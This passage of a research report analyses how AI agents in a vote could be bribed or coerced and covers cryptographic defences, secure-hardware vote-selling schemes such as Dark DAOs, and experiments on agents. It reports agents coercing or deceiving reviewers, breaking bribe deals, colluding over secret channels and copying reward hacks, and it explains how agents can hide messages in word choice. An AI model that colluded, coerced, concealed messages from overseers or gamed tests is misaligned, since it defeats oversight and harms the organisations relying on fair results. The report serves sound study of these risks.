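This requires the owner to trust what the ballot box reports. An ordinary proof that the encrypted ballot on the public board contains the vote would convince the owner, but it would also convince the supplier. *Designated Verifier Proofs and Their Applications* (Jakobsson, Sako and Impagliazzo, 1996) introduces a designated-verifier proof, which convinces one chosen party, who cannot use it to convince anyone else. In one of the paper's examples, a voting centre wants to show a voter that it counted his vote,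 without enabling an armed coercer to make him prove how he voted.

To convince only the owner, the ballot box proves that either the ballot contains a vote for the rival or whoever made the proof knows the owner's secret key. The owner knows that nobody else has its key, so it concludes that the ballot contains a vote for the rival. The supplier can't conclude this, because the owner could have used its key to make the proof itself, whatever the ballot contains.

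The ballot box makes the proof in this example because an agent that knew its ballot's random number would already have a receipt.

### How the proof works

An ordinary zero-knowledge proof of this kind consists of an opening number, a challenge and an answer. As with the TRIP registration machine, a prover that knows the challenge in advance can fake a proof by working backwards to an opening number and an answer that fit. Jakobsson and colleagues designed a version that only the owner can fake in this way.

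To make a genuine proof, the ballot box follows these steps:

1. It picks a number and seals it in a digital envelope, called a trapdoor commitment. The box can't change the number afterwards, but anyone with the owner's secret key can open the envelope to show any number they like.
2. It calculates the opening number.
3. It puts the envelope and the opening number into a public formula whose result nobody can predict. The challenge is that result plus the sealed number.
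4. It works out the answer and sends everything to the owner, who checks that the parts fit together.

In a small example with numbers chosen for this report, the owner's secret key is 3, so the public key is 2³ = 8. To seal a number w, the box picks a random number r, calculates 2ʷ × 8ʳ, and keeps the remainder after division by 23. Sealing 4 with r = 5 gives 3, and so does sealing 7 with r = 4. The secret key makes matches like this easy to find. With numbers of realistic size, nobody without the key could find one.

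Suppose the envelope is the number 3, the box sealed 4 in it, and the public formula gives 2. The box then has to answer the challenge 4 + 2 = 6. An owner can forge a proof by choosing the challenge 9 in advance and working backwards to an opening number and answer that fit. When the formula gives 2, the owner opens the envelope as 7, because 7 + 2 = 9. The forged proof passes every check and looks just like a genuine one.

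The supplier gains nothing by demanding the owner's secret key along with the proof, because the owner could have forged the proof before handing over the key.

### When the proof convinces the wrong person

The protection depends on the supplier believing that the owner could have forged the proof. An owner that wants to sell its agent's vote can try to remove that possibility by generating its key together with the supplier, with each keeping a share, as Jakobsson and colleagues describe. The owner then can't forge a proof alone, and the supplier knows it didn't help forge one, so a genuine proof convinces the supplier. Jakobsson and colleagues propose making people prove that they know their whole secret key when they register, in a setting where they can't communicate with anyone else. Secure hardware could cause the same problem by showing that the owner's key never left a device that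 makes no forgeries.

A proof can also convince outsiders if they trust the owner not to forge. In the contract vote, a corrupt agent might intercept the proof on its way to the owner and show it to the supplier. An owner that knew nothing about the bribe would have had no reason to forge a proof, so the supplier would probably believe it. Jakobsson and colleagues suggest encrypting proofs so that only the intended reader can see them. The owner could also give its agent forged proofs of every possible vote, which would make any proof the agent produced worthless. (This last suggestion is original to this report.)

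One proof can convince all five companies at once if they combine their keys so that forging a proof would take all five. Each company would believe a genuine proof because it knows it didn't help forge one. According to Jakobsson and colleagues, an outsider would learn nothing from the proof because the five could have forged it together. That seems doubtful in a case of bribery. If one company showed the supplier a group proof that its agent took the bribe, the supplier could reasonably think the other four would never have helped fake it, so a separate proof for each owner would be safer.

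The property that stops a briber can also hinder an honest owner. If an owner's agent took a bribe, the owner couldn't use its proof of the agent's conduct in court, because the other side would point out that the owner could have forged it. The ballot box could make a separate proof for the judge, but only if it still had the ballot's random number and cooperated.

*Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) already proposes designated-verifier proofs for auditing AI agents. The proof shows an auditor that an agent's output closely matches what the agent produces when rerun, without revealing the output or the prompts. Only the chosen auditor can check the proof, which also stops a compromised agent from looking for a more lenient auditor. The proof is useless as evidence to anyone else, which the paper calls "a deliberate design choice".

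### Sello: encrypted receipts on a public log

Encrypting receipts for the owner might seem to achieve the same thing more simply. Figuera's protocol, Sello, does this. It addresses the problem that an agent, or the company running it, can falsify the agent's log, and it does so by having the service that the agent calls sign the receipt instead. If the ballot box in the contract vote used Sello, the process would be as follows:

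1. The agent presents an authorisation token, a signed digital pass that also contains its owner's public encryption key.
2. The ballot box checks the token and accepts the vote.
3. The box writes a receipt containing the type of action, the time, whether the action succeeded, and hashes of what the agent sent and received. A hash is a short fingerprint of some data, and the same data always gives the same hash.
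4. The box encrypts the receipt with the owner's key, signs the encrypted version, and posts it to a public log. Independent witnesses make it hard for the log's operator to alter old entries unnoticed.
5. The owner searches the log for the hash of the token, checks the signature and decrypts the receipt.

In Figuera's tests, a signed receipt took up only 467 bytes and about half a millisecond of computing time. But Figuera acknowledges that no services had adopted Sello in 2026, and that an agent leaves no receipt when it acts without calling a participating service.

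Sello was created in response to false logs, and Figuera's security analysis doesn't cover bribes or threats. The analysis below of who could convince whom is original to this report.

#### What the agent can show the supplier

The agent can't decrypt its own receipt. It also can't encrypt a copy of what it sent and compare the result with the receipt, because the ballot box uses fresh random numbers for each encryption. Sello therefore gives the agent no proof of how it voted.

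But the agent has its token, and Figuera notes that anyone who holds the token can calculate its hash and find all the receipts linked to it. The supplier could demand the token and check whether the agent used the ballot box. That would be enough to enforce an order to abstain, one of the attacks that receipt-freeness alone doesn't stop.

#### What anyone can read on the log

Some of each log entry is readable without any key:

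| Visible information | What it reveals |
|---|---|
| Identifier of the signing key | Which service the agent called |
| Hash of the token | Which calls used the same token, and whose they were if the reader has the token |
| Time the log added the entry | Roughly when the agent made the call |
| Length of the entry | Possibly whether the call succeeded |

The length of an encrypted receipt reveals the length of its contents, because encryption adds a fixed 48 bytes. Each receipt records the result as "success", "error" or "denied", which have seven, five and six letters. If two receipts are otherwise the same length, an observer can tell which call failed. If a ballot box added the chosen supplier's name to the receipt, the length could also reveal the vote. Padding all receipts to the same length would prevent this.

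The name of the service can be just as revealing. Suppose the supplier threatens an agent, and the agent reports the threat to the organisers through a complaints service that also uses Sello. If the supplier has the agent's token, it will see a receipt from the complaints service appear a few minutes after the threat. Using a different token for each service would help, as long as the supplier didn't know to ask for the one used with the complaints service.

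Figuera suggests reducing this problem with private information retrieval, which lets people search a database without revealing what they are looking for. That would hide the owner's searches from the log's operator, but it wouldn't stop a supplier with the token from making the same search.

Another of Figuera's ideas might work better. Some services would post a routine receipt every few seconds, whether or not the agent had called them, to make missing receipts detectable. If these looked exactly like real receipts, they would also hide the times when the agent voted or complained.

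#### What the owner can pass on

An owner that has decrypted a receipt can convince anyone, including the supplier, that its contents came from the ballot box. The ballot box signed the encrypted version, and the owner can't forge that signature. To show what the signed receipt contains, the owner can give the supplier its private key, or reveal only the one-off key for that receipt, with a zero-knowledge proof that the key is correct.

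The receipt contains only a hash of what the agent sent, but this gives little protection when there are few possible votes. If the agent sent the plain name of a supplier, the briber can hash both names and see which one matches. If the agent sent an encrypted ballot, the hash identifies the ballot without revealing the vote, so the briber can check the vote only if the agent or its owner can open that ballot.

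Sello gives the owner only weak secrecy because the owner can sell its receipts. Figuera suggests also encrypting receipts for a regulator, who could then read them without the owner's help. This would make audits easier, but a corrupt official could sell the receipts.

A change to the design could make the receipts useless to the supplier. The ballot box could seal each receipt in one of the digital envelopes described above and sign only the envelope, instead of signing an encrypted receipt. It would privately send the owner the unsigned contents and the number needed to open the envelope. The owner would know that the contents were genuine, because the box can't open the envelope in two ways. The public log would still show that the box had issued a receipt. But the owner could open the envelope to show any vote, so the supplier would learn nothing from it. Like most receipt-free elections,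 this design needs a private channel, here from the ballot box to the owner, because a supplier that watched the contents arrive would know they were genuine.

### When the owner is the one bribed or threatened

So far the owner has mostly been someone with a good reason to check its agent. But a supplier can also bribe or threaten the owner directly, which may be easier than influencing the agent.

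The owner is now in the voter's position, and the agent is the voter's equipment. With ordinary Sello receipts for plain votes, the owner can prove that its agent obeyed, so a bribe of 10 is enough. With a designated-verifier proof, the owner can produce equally convincing evidence whichever way its agent voted, so the supplier has to rely on the published result. If the other four agents are equally likely to vote either way, the smallest bribe that works rises to about 27, as in the earlier calculation for five voters. The proof also protects a threatened owner, because the supplier can't tell an obedient owner from one that forged its evidence.

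Besides passing on receipts, an owner can let the supplier watch the agent at work, install a program the supplier wrote, or hand over the agent's voting credential. Designated-verifier proofs don't prevent any of this. Jakobsson and colleagues assume that the attacker doesn't completely control the person who receives the proof, since such an attacker would in effect be that person.

False credentials offer some protection if the organisers give the owner the real credential in private. The owner can then install the supplier's program, give it a false credential, and cast the real vote elsewhere, and the supplier can't tell. This fails if the supplier controls every device the owner could vote from.

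The organisers could also hide each agent's vote from its owner. That would stop an owner from checking whether its agent had obeyed a corrupt order, but it would also stop an honest owner from finding out that its agent had taken a bribe. It would achieve little against a corrupt owner, because an owner that writes the agent's program knows how it will vote without seeing the vote. To protect the other companies, the organisers would have to control the voting program as well, and the owners would have to trust them with it.

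## How can proof leak out of an AI agent anyway?

A person leaves a polling booth with only a memory of the vote, which nobody else can inspect. An AI agent runs on a computer, and other people may be able to copy its memory, run it again or record everything it does. Any of these may prove how the agent voted, even if the ballot box gives out no receipts.

### Handing over everything the agent knows

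An agent that wants to convince the supplier can send it everything in its memory, including its credentials, instructions and work log. Most of this proves little. For example, an agent that voted for the rival could still log a vote for the supplier. The memory is a receipt only if the supplier can check part of it against something else, such as by matching the agent's random number to a published ballot.

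People can also find evidence convincing even if someone could have forged it. Leiken and Park (2025) point out that courts have always dealt with forgeable evidence and rely on factors outside cryptographic models to decide what to believe. A supplier could likewise check an agent's log against messages the supplier has already received from that agent. But a language model can write a long, consistent false log far more easily than a person can, so the supplier has a reason to distrust the log.

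Secrets that the supplier can test are a bigger problem. A human voter can plausibly claim to have lost one, but an agent's host may keep backups, and the agent can't prove that it deleted every copy. If an agent hands over its whole memory, the organisers can't tell its ballot from the supplier's, which is the problem behind the impossibility result of Qiao and colleagues. Keeping the real credential in a separate voting program helps, as long as the supplier can't demand that program's memory too.

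### Running the agent again

A supplier with a copy of the model behind an agent can give the copy the same input as the agent and see how it votes. If the model always gives the same answer to the same input, one run is enough. If its output is partly random, the supplier can run it many times to estimate the odds of each vote. If the copy voted for the rival in 97 of 100 runs, the supplier would know before the real vote which agent to threaten.

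The supplier has to give the copy the same input the agent had, though. The supplier can easily predict the votes of five agents that use the same popular model and see only the two public bids. If an owner adds private instructions, the supplier can demand to see them, but the rerun won't prove how the agent voted, because the owner can hand over false instructions that make the copy vote as the supplier wants.

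An audit rule could accidentally make proof possible. If every owner had to publish a hash of its agent's instructions before the vote, an owner could show the supplier the real instructions, and the supplier could check them against the hash and rerun the agent. Organisers who want such a record should collect it privately.

On blockchains, people already make money by simulating other people's programs. Sun and colleagues describe traders who delegate their decisions to small programs. Whoever decides the order of the trades can run those programs first, find the most profitable response, and insert their own trade just before or after the program's. Sun and colleagues note that simulation encourages cooperation but also gives an advantage to the side that can simulate the other.

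Someone with a copy of the model can also infer hidden instructions from what the agent writes. Suppose an agent publishes a 50-word comment, and each word is 10% more likely if its owner told it to vote for the supplier than if its owner told it to vote for the rival. The whole comment is then about 117 times as likely under the first instruction (1.1⁵⁰). An agent that publishes only an encrypted ballot gives no such clue. This calculation and the examples of reruns and hashes above are original to this report.

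### Markers in free text

An agent can hide a message in ordinary writing through its choice of words. If a comment has 20 places where either of two synonyms would fit, the agent can encode any of about a million messages agreed in advance. The message "I obeyed" proves nothing, because a disobedient agent could send it too. But the agent could use the same method to send a real receipt, such as a random number, even if its owner reads everything it sends.

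Limiting an agent to a fixed set of answers makes this much slower. Each choice from eight possible answers conveys three binary digits, so the agent would need 86 such choices to pass on a random number of 256 binary digits.

A menu protects less when the organisers publish each answer beside a vote, because the supplier can identify a ballot by its combination of vote and answer, as in pattern voting. In this example, also original to this report, each of the five agents votes for one of two suppliers and gives one of eight standard reasons, and the organisers publish the ballots without names. The supplier tells one agent to vote for it and give reason 7. If the other four are equally likely to choose any of the 16 combinations, there is a 77% chance that none of them chooses this one. The distinguishing gap is therefore at least 0.77, and a bribe of 13 is enough to offset a loss of 10.

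The organisers can fix this by publishing the totals for votes and reasons separately. The agent can then give reason 7 and vote for the rival, and the supplier learns nothing from the reasons. The smallest bribe that works returns to about 27, the same as when the organisers publish only vote totals.

### Turning a private message into public evidence

Secure hardware is a more serious problem, because it can make an untrustworthy party's evidence believable. *Circumventing Cryptographic Deniability with Remote Attestation* (Gunn, Vieitez Parra and Asokan, 2019) demonstrated this on the messaging app Signal. When Alice writes to Bob on Signal, Bob's phone can verify that the message came from her. Bob can't use a transcript to convince anyone else, because he holds the keys needed to forge one. Designated-verifier proofs work on the same principle.

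The attack takes away Bob's ability to forge:

1. A program inside secure hardware on Bob's device generates one of the temporary keys for the conversation and never reveals it.
2. The program receives Alice's messages and checks that they are authentic.
3. It produces a signed attestation of the whole transcript.

A sceptical outsider can now rule out forgery, because Bob never had the key. The outsider has to trust the hardware's manufacturer, but not Bob. Gunn and colleagues prove that Alice can't detect the change. One student with no experience of the hardware, Intel's SGX, built a working version in under three months. Using it in public would also require a signing key on Intel's approved list, which Gunn and colleagues thought a well-funded attacker could get.

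An owner that receives a private message from the ballot box is in Bob's position. According to Gunn and colleagues, a device that can find out how its user voted can generally prove that vote to someone else. If people are allowed to vote again, the device's hardware can change the voter's password after the first vote so that the voter can't log in to change it.

The method also has honest uses. For example, a cheap airbag sensor could share a secret key with secure hardware in the car, which would check the sensor's messages and sign them for accident investigators. The same method would remove the deniability of the shared-key receipts that some developers propose for AI agents.

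Gunn and colleagues suggest using attestation as a defence too. Before Alice sends anything, Bob's device can prove to her that his key is outside the secure hardware, so he could still forge a transcript. This works against attackers who can only change the software on Bob's device, but those who can add hardware can put the whole device, including the defence, inside another attested system. Gunn and colleagues prove that no messaging protocol can prevent this if it lets the recipient's device verify who sent a message. Comparing keys in person still works, because the device can't attest to a check made outside it. The owners of AI agents could do this, but it would be impractical for agents that deal with thousands of strangers.

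### Selling a vote without giving up the key

Secure hardware can also control how an agent votes, which removes the need for a receipt. *DAO Decentralization* (Austgen, Fábrega and colleagues, 2023) presents a working example aimed at decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), which are groups that follow rules written into a blockchain program. Their members usually vote in proportion to the tokens they hold. In November 2023, DAOs controlled more than $17 billion.

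Selling a vote normally requires trust. A voter who hands over a private key could lose all the money it controls, and a voter who keeps it could take the bribe and vote the other way. Secure hardware solves both problems by holding the key and restricting its use, which Austgen and colleagues call key encumbrance. They call an organisation that uses it to buy votes in secret a Dark DAO. Their prototype targeted Snapshot, a popular voting platform, and a sale works as follows:

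1. The voter opens an account whose private key exists only inside the secure hardware. The voter can still use the account to hold and move money.
2. A briber deposits money and specifies the vote it wants on a particular proposal.
3. The voter accepts and loses the ability to sign any vote on that proposal.
4. The program signs the vote the briber asked for, and the voter collects the payment.

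The voter can't cheat by signing a different vote in advance, because a Snapshot vote includes a code that depends on the proposal's exact text and when it was created. Opening an account, joining the scheme and collecting one bribe cost the voter about a third of a US cent in fees.

The voter can still unplug the machine, so a single device guarantees only that the vote will go to the briber or to nobody. But a network of such devices can keep running if one goes offline.

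Outsiders can't tell who is taking part in a Dark DAO, because the accounts look like any others. A briber sees only the addresses behind the votes it buys. The targeted DAO's organisers could pose as bribers to expose sellers, but they would have to pay for each vote, which would encourage more people to sell. Even a small Dark DAO could damage trust in an election, since nobody would know how small it was.

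A second version makes selling votes even easier. Someone swaps DAO tokens for new ones that carry the same ownership rights but no vote. The program auctions the votes, and holders of the new tokens share the proceeds. People can buy these tokens on an ordinary exchange without arranging a bribe themselves. This version hides less, because the number of new tokens reveals how many votes are for sale.

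The prototypes show that Dark DAOs are feasible and cheap, but not that anyone uses them. The security analysis assumes that the hardware works perfectly and does not cover clues such as the timing of transactions. Austgen and colleagues did not consider Dark DAOs a current threat in 2023, because a few large holders still dominated most DAOs.

The underlying technology has spread since then. *Liquefaction* (Austgen, Fábrega and colleagues, 2024) presents a wallet platform that lets people privately rent out, share or pool their keys. Oasis, whose blockchain the Dark DAO prototypes used, promotes restricted keys for ordinary business. Its *Key Encumbrance & Programmable Policies for Onchain Apps* explains how a customer can let someone else sign under set conditions and later withdraw that permission. Austgen and colleagues found that setting up an encumbered account was awkward for ordinary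 users, but a capable AI agent could probably do it without help.

### Why false credentials may not help

*TEEvil* (2019), an earlier study of leasing out online identities through secure hardware, considers whether secure voting systems could stop this kind of sale. It calls receipt-freeness "completely ineffective" and finds that coercion resistance does little once the hardware has valid voting credentials. Austgen and colleagues go further, saying that Dark DAOs effectively break all the coercion-resistant designs they discuss.

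That may be too strong for systems with false credentials, because much depends on where the voter gets the real one. Someone who registers alone in a booth, with no recording device, can later give the hardware a false credential. An AI agent that registers online may already be running inside the secure hardware, which can then read the real credential when it arrives. The organisers would have to deliver the credential to the agent's owner by a route the hardware can't monitor. A similar condition applies to the Airlock, the program that checks an agent's every action under a contract. False credentials defeat a bribe that goes through the Airlock only if the agent received the real credential outside it.

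### Bribery on a large scale

Austgen and colleagues also argue that spreading voting power more widely raises the risk of large-scale bribery. They group members who want the same outcomes into blocs, and treat a DAO as more decentralised when its largest bloc is smaller.

Suppose a DAO has 100 tokens and a proposal needs more than 50. If the largest bloc holds 40, a briber who belongs to it has to buy just over 10 more. If the largest bloc holds 5, the briber has to buy just over 45. The theorems therefore show that a briber has to reach more people when power is more widely spread, but not that someone is more likely to attempt bribery.

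That depends partly on the cost of bribery, and the paper makes two claims about this that seem to conflict. One is that bribery becomes more expensive as power spreads, because the briber has to coordinate more people with different interests. The other is that a given number of votes costs less to buy from many small holders than from a few large ones, because each small holder has less influence on the result and so less reason to refuse. Both could be true if coordination is the main expense. A Dark DAO would then be most useful in a decentralised organisation, because it makes coordination cheap and lets the briber take advantage of the low price of small holders' votes.

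A Dark DAO could also run Dal Bó's nearly free bribery scheme despite a secret ballot, because the program itself casts each seller's vote and so needs no separate proof of it.

### Proving that nothing restricts a key

One possible defence is to let people vote only if they prove that they can use their keys freely. An ordinary zero-knowledge proof isn't enough, because secure hardware can prove that it knows a key while still restricting what the voter does with it. Kelkar, Babel and colleagues, in *Complete Knowledge*, designed proofs that work only if the key passes unencrypted through a channel where the voter can read it. They offer two versions:

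- The voter puts the key into a special program in secure hardware. The program shows the voter the key on request and attests that it does so.
- The voter solves a puzzle within a time limit on a chip made for mining cryptocurrency. These chips accept only unencrypted inputs, and the inputs needed to solve the puzzle almost certainly reveal the key.

Once the key has passed through such a channel, the voter may have kept a copy. The briber then can't be sure that hardware controls every use of the key, so the briber has no guarantee of getting the vote it paid for.

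The proof has an important gap. Kelkar and colleagues acknowledge that it shows only that somebody could read the key, and that this might not be the voter. They expect it to deter bribery anyway, because few people would let a briber see a key that also controls their money. An AI agent's voting key might control nothing else. Its owner could then let the supplier run the proof and keep the key, and would risk only the vote it was already selling. Organisers could restore the deterrent by requiring a key that also controls a deposit. (This argument about AI agents is original to this report.)

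Complete Knowledge also can't fully fix systems that rely on false credentials, because a coercer can still learn from the hardware which credential is real. It is more useful where people can vote again, since a voter with free use of the key can replace a vote cast under pressure.

Another obstacle is that proofs of this kind require a huge number of hashes, which is why their designers suggested using old Bitcoin-mining machines, as D'Antona, Hoffmann and Pietrzak (2026) point out in *SPoCK*. Their own version makes the voter calculate the hashes one after another. This is especially effective against voters who restrict a key's use by splitting it among several computers, because those computers have to exchange messages at every step. Far fewer hashes are then enough, so honest voters might be able to use ordinary computers. A variant that also needs a lot of memory gives better protection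 against secure hardware.

### Changing keys in secret

Vitalik Buterin proposed Minimal Anti-Collusion Infrastructure (MACI) in 2019. It lets voters secretly replace their keys. Voters send encrypted messages to an operator, who counts the votes. If the supplier demands an agent's key, the agent can send a message replacing it before handing it over. The operator ignores any vote the supplier signs with the old key, and the supplier can't tell.

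Kelkar and colleagues observe that this creates a race, because if the supplier gets the working key first, it can replace the key and shut the agent out. Requiring a deposit discourages voters from sharing their keys, but the scheme still does not meet formal definitions of coercion resistance. Key encumbrance also defeats the scheme, because the hardware can block any message that would replace the key. Kelkar and colleagues say that Buterin noted this weakness in his original proposal, and that Complete Knowledge could fix it.

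The operator could also leak proof, because it has to decrypt the messages to count the votes. A zero-knowledge proof prevents the operator from announcing a false result, but the operator could still tell the supplier which keys were valid and how each agent voted. The supplier might find it easier to bribe one operator than three agents. Dividing the decryption key among several operators, as Juels and colleagues do with their talliers, would make this harder.

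### Publishing results later or together

Snapshot's "shielded voting" hides votes until voting ends and then reveals them all. This stops people from copying one another during the vote, but a briber can wait for the reveal before paying. If an owner would accept 10 today or 10.50 in a year, delaying payment by a year raises the price of a bribe by 5%. Austgen and colleagues also doubt that temporary secrecy fully removes the pressure to vote with influential members, who will eventually see the votes.

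Publishing several results together can hide more. Suppose the same two suppliers compete for four contracts, and a different group of five agents decides each one. Each agent not under pressure has a 10% chance of voting for the worse supplier. The figures below are original to this report. They again assume that one agent is under pressure and that its owner loses 10 by obeying.

| What the organisers publish | Distinguishing gap | Smallest bribe that works |
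|---|---|---|
| Totals for each contract | 0.66 | About 15 |
| The winner of each contract and one combined total | 0.29 | About 35 |
| Only the winner of each contract | 0.05 | About 200 |

Combining totals doesn't help if the other agents are equally likely to vote either way, because the winner alone then reveals as much as the full totals. Delaying or combining the published results also doesn't stop a Dark DAO, which controls the vote and so doesn't need to learn it from the results.

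### When people can forge attestations

Attacks on secure hardware have become cheap. *The $1,000 Attack That Rewrote Blockchain Privacy* (Noda, 2026) describes TEE.fail, an attack that broke Intel's SGX and TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP and exposed cryptographic keys. Researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University carried it out with electronics costing less than $1,000. Someone who extracts the key that a device uses to sign attestations can forge them. The attack requires physical access, so those who own or host the machine are best placed to carry it out.

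Whether forged attestations help or hurt coercers depends on what they are supposed to prove, as these examples, original to this report, show:

| Forged claim | Who benefits |
|---|---|
| "This agent voted for the supplier" | The owner, which collects the bribe while its agent votes for the better product |
| "Nothing restricts this voting key" | The briber, because a restricted key passes the Complete Knowledge test |
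| "This agent completed its inspection" | A dishonest firm, which receives an inspection without providing one |

An owner offered $20,000 for its agent's vote could afford $1,000 for a forgery. If every disobedient owner could buy one, the supplier would have no reason to pay. The two firms that trade inspections would also lose their proof.

Kelkar and colleagues warn that breaking secure hardware doesn't necessarily free a restricted key, because the person who can break it may not be the voter who wants the key. A Dark DAO can also divide keys among several computers instead of using secure hardware. But if a briber hosts the hardware, sellers have a new reason to refuse, since the briber might extract their keys and take their money.

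Suppliers can respond to forgeries by accepting attestations only from machines in a data centre they trust, where the agent's owner can't touch the hardware. Many AI agents already run on rented machines in data centres, so cheap physical attacks may protect them less than they would protect an agent running in its owner's office.

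## What have experiments with AI agents shown about collusion and coercion?

The formula for the smallest effective bribe assumes that an agent weighs the money against its owner's loss. Language models may not do that. They might refuse every bribe, give in to empty threats, or tell a coercer the truth about how they voted. Researchers have begun to test models in such situations, but few have tried to measure the effect of secrecy.

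### Threats

Smith and colleagues ran the most direct test of coercion between AI agents. In three of their settings, one agent asked another to approve something it should have rejected: a plan that broke data protection rules, code with a security flaw, or a report that departed from its registered method. The researchers told the first agent to persuade, deceive or coerce the reviewer. For coercion, they also gave it ways to harm the reviewer or a person in the scenario. They compared approval rates with those in runs that had no such instruction.

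| | Rise in approvals where the agent attempted it | Rise across all runs with the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | 36 points | 31 points |
| Persuasion | 18 points | 19 points |
| Coercion | 15 points | 6 points |

The second coercion figure is lower largely because one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, refused in 95% of its coercion runs. The first figure is probably too high, because the runs in which an agent attempted coercion may differ from the rest in other ways. A method that corrects for this gave an effect of 6 to 10 points. The reviewers under pressure also had more chances to approve, since the comparison runs ended at the reviewer's first decision.

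Threats may explain even less than that, because the attackers nearly always argued their case as well, and no reviewer that approved after a threat gave the threat as its reason. Of the reviewers that rejected after a threat, 80% mentioned it and 77% said it had no bearing on their decision. Smith and colleagues offer another reading, that arguments let a reviewer give in to a threat without appearing to.

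In a fourth setting, two agents negotiated a meeting time. The attacker got its preferred slot in 54% of runs with coercion and 3% without it, but 45% of the coercion runs ended with no meeting, which largely cancelled the gains.

In all four settings, the attacker learned what the other agent decided, so the distinguishing gap was 1, the easiest case for a coercer. Even then, threats had modest effects. The experiments didn't test what would happen if the reviewer could decide in secret.

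Smith and colleagues' reviewers may also have responded weakly to threats because their job was to apply a written policy. The restaurant scenarios of Oesterheld and colleagues gave the model the role of someone with something to lose, and models often gave in even to pointless threats. The instructions that fixed this problem told the model to ignore bluffs but always to give in to highly effective threats. A model's resistance to threats in one role is therefore poor evidence of how it would respond in another.

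A forthcoming paper by Karbing, Torr and Hammond, *How LLMs distinguish threats from offers* (2026), may help explain such differences. According to Smith and colleagues, it studies how models reason about threats and offers, but not how well they use them.

### Bribes

*The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) studies vote buying among AI agents. Groups of five agents elected a manager every five rounds, and candidates could send voters private offers. Only the Claude and Qwen models offered deals when the manager earned no salary, but five of the six models did when the position was salaried.

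Nothing enforced these deals, and the parties kept only 18% of those that the researchers could trace. Voters broke 39% and managers broke 33%. One would expect this without enforcement, but the experiment didn't vary whether candidates could check the votes, so it can't show whether secrecy caused the failures. The definition of a deal was also loose enough to include a candidate promising to reward agents that cooperate and asking for a vote, as human politicians often do.

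Seyedin and colleagues varied the visibility of punishments. When everyone could see whom the manager punished and why, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o and Grok 3 never broke their word about how much they would contribute to the group. When punishments were anonymous, they broke it in 2% to 4% of cases. These differences are small and come from only five trials of each set-up. The manager could see every contribution in all conditions, so the experiment did not vary how secret the agents' own actions were.

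*SocialGym* (2026) includes a game in which merchants can offer an inspector a bribe to let a bag through. The merchant has to pay if the inspector lets the bag through, so the inspector needs no further proof to collect the bribe. Inspectors opened 53% of the bags that came with a bribe and 55% of those that didn't, although 85% of the bags with a bribe contained contraband, compared with 29% of the others. On average, bribes made little difference to how often inspectors opened bags, though they may have caused both leniency and suspicion, with the two effects cancelling out.

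A small pilot in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) tested threats and rewards for silence on voting agents. None of the planned comparisons showed a clear change in how the agents voted. But the threats and rewards were aimed at what the agents said in public, not their votes, and each combination of model, message and other conditions had only six of the 672 ballots.

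### Secret channels and secret tools

Collusion has been easier to produce. In *COLOSSEUM*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave groups of agents a shared task, such as dividing up work, and opened a secret channel between two of the agents. Most of the nineteen models showed some collusion, even though nobody told the two agents to collude. The researchers measured collusion both from the agents' messages and from how far their actions favoured the pair or hurt the group.

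The two measures often gave different results. Agents that planned to collude often chose actions that weren't collusive, which Nakamura and colleagues call "collusion on paper". A leaked conversation is therefore poor proof of what an agent did, even if a coercer can read the agent's promise to obey. Collusive messages can also look innocent. The paper's sample message for unprompted collusion proposes avoiding duplicate work, which sounds like ordinary teamwork.

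In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) tested whether agents would choose to collude. In two four-player games, they offered players a private channel or secret hints to share with one partner, and described these tools as unfair to the others. Ten of twelve models accepted at least 98% of the time.

When the offer didn't mention unfairness, the two models that had refused it took the private channel, Claude Sonnet 4.5 every time and Qwen2.5-72B 58% of the time. Newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, showed the same pattern. A model's refusal of an offer that mentions unfairness is therefore weak evidence that it would refuse the same offer without that mention.

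An agent willing to collude also needs a partner that agrees. GPT-4.1 accepted the secret hints every time, but only 3% of its attempted alliances formed, because it nearly always picked Claude Sonnet 4.5, which refused.

Both studies hid the agents' communication but not their actions. In Zeng and Rudzicz's games, allies could see whether a partner turned against them, so they had the proof that a collusive deal needs. Neither study tested whether allies would stay loyal if they could betray each other unseen.

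### Enforcement and missing proof

Visible results can also help those who want to stop collusion. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, simulated markets in which two AI firms repeatedly chose how much of each product to sell. Such firms can collude by dividing the products between them. The researchers compared three arrangements, with 90 runs of each:

- With no rules against collusion, 50% of runs ended in severe collusion.
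- A written ban in the agents' instructions brought no reliable improvement.
- With enforced rules, severe collusion fell to 5.6%, or five runs.

Under the enforced rules, one program looked for signs of collusion in the public market results. A second applied penalties from a published rulebook and kept a permanent log. The experiment tested these parts together, so it can't show how much each contributed, but it does show that a penalty tied to evidence worked where an instruction didn't. Public results helped the enforcer, much as visible prices helped sellers collude in the earlier pricing experiments.

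Taking away agents' ability to prove their work can even cause collusion. In *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026), two agents checked each other's work under a rule that they could accept it only after reading a complete log. The logs were at least 2,000 characters long, but the channel carried only 200 characters at a time for two rounds, so an agent that followed the rule had to reject everything. Accepting usually earned a higher reward, and pairs began accepting each other's unverified work. After being told that the rewards had stopped, pairs still did so in 56%, 97% or 100% of rounds, depending on which of three models they were built on.

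Cahyono then removed the limit on messages and planted faults in one agent's work. The other agent, now able to read the full log, accepted the faulty work in only 2 of 135 cases. The "collusion" was partly a reasonable response to a rule the agents could not follow. Designers still have reason for concern, because honest agents that have no way to prove their work may learn to stop asking for proof.

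### Cheating that other agents can see

A public record also lets agents learn from one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that they could pass only by cheating, which their instructions forbade. Agents could read their teammates' earlier code and see whether the system had accepted it. The share of agents that cheated was 4% when the record contained only honest work and 94% when it contained an accepted cheat.

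In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that saw them still cheated. Warnings from honest agents worked better than rejection. When nobody warned the others, 61 of 80 agents followed a single cheater. One warning cut that number to 12, and a second cut it to 2. But once the system had accepted a cheat, 82% of agents copied it despite a warning. Behavior also differed greatly between models. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

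This suggests a second drawback to publishing votes with names attached in the contract vote. The list would give the supplier proof of how each agent voted, and it could also show the other agents that one of them took a bribe and got away with it. The effect might be weaker than in Vaid's experiments, where the record also gave agents working code to imitate, because a bribed agent already knows how to vote for the supplier.

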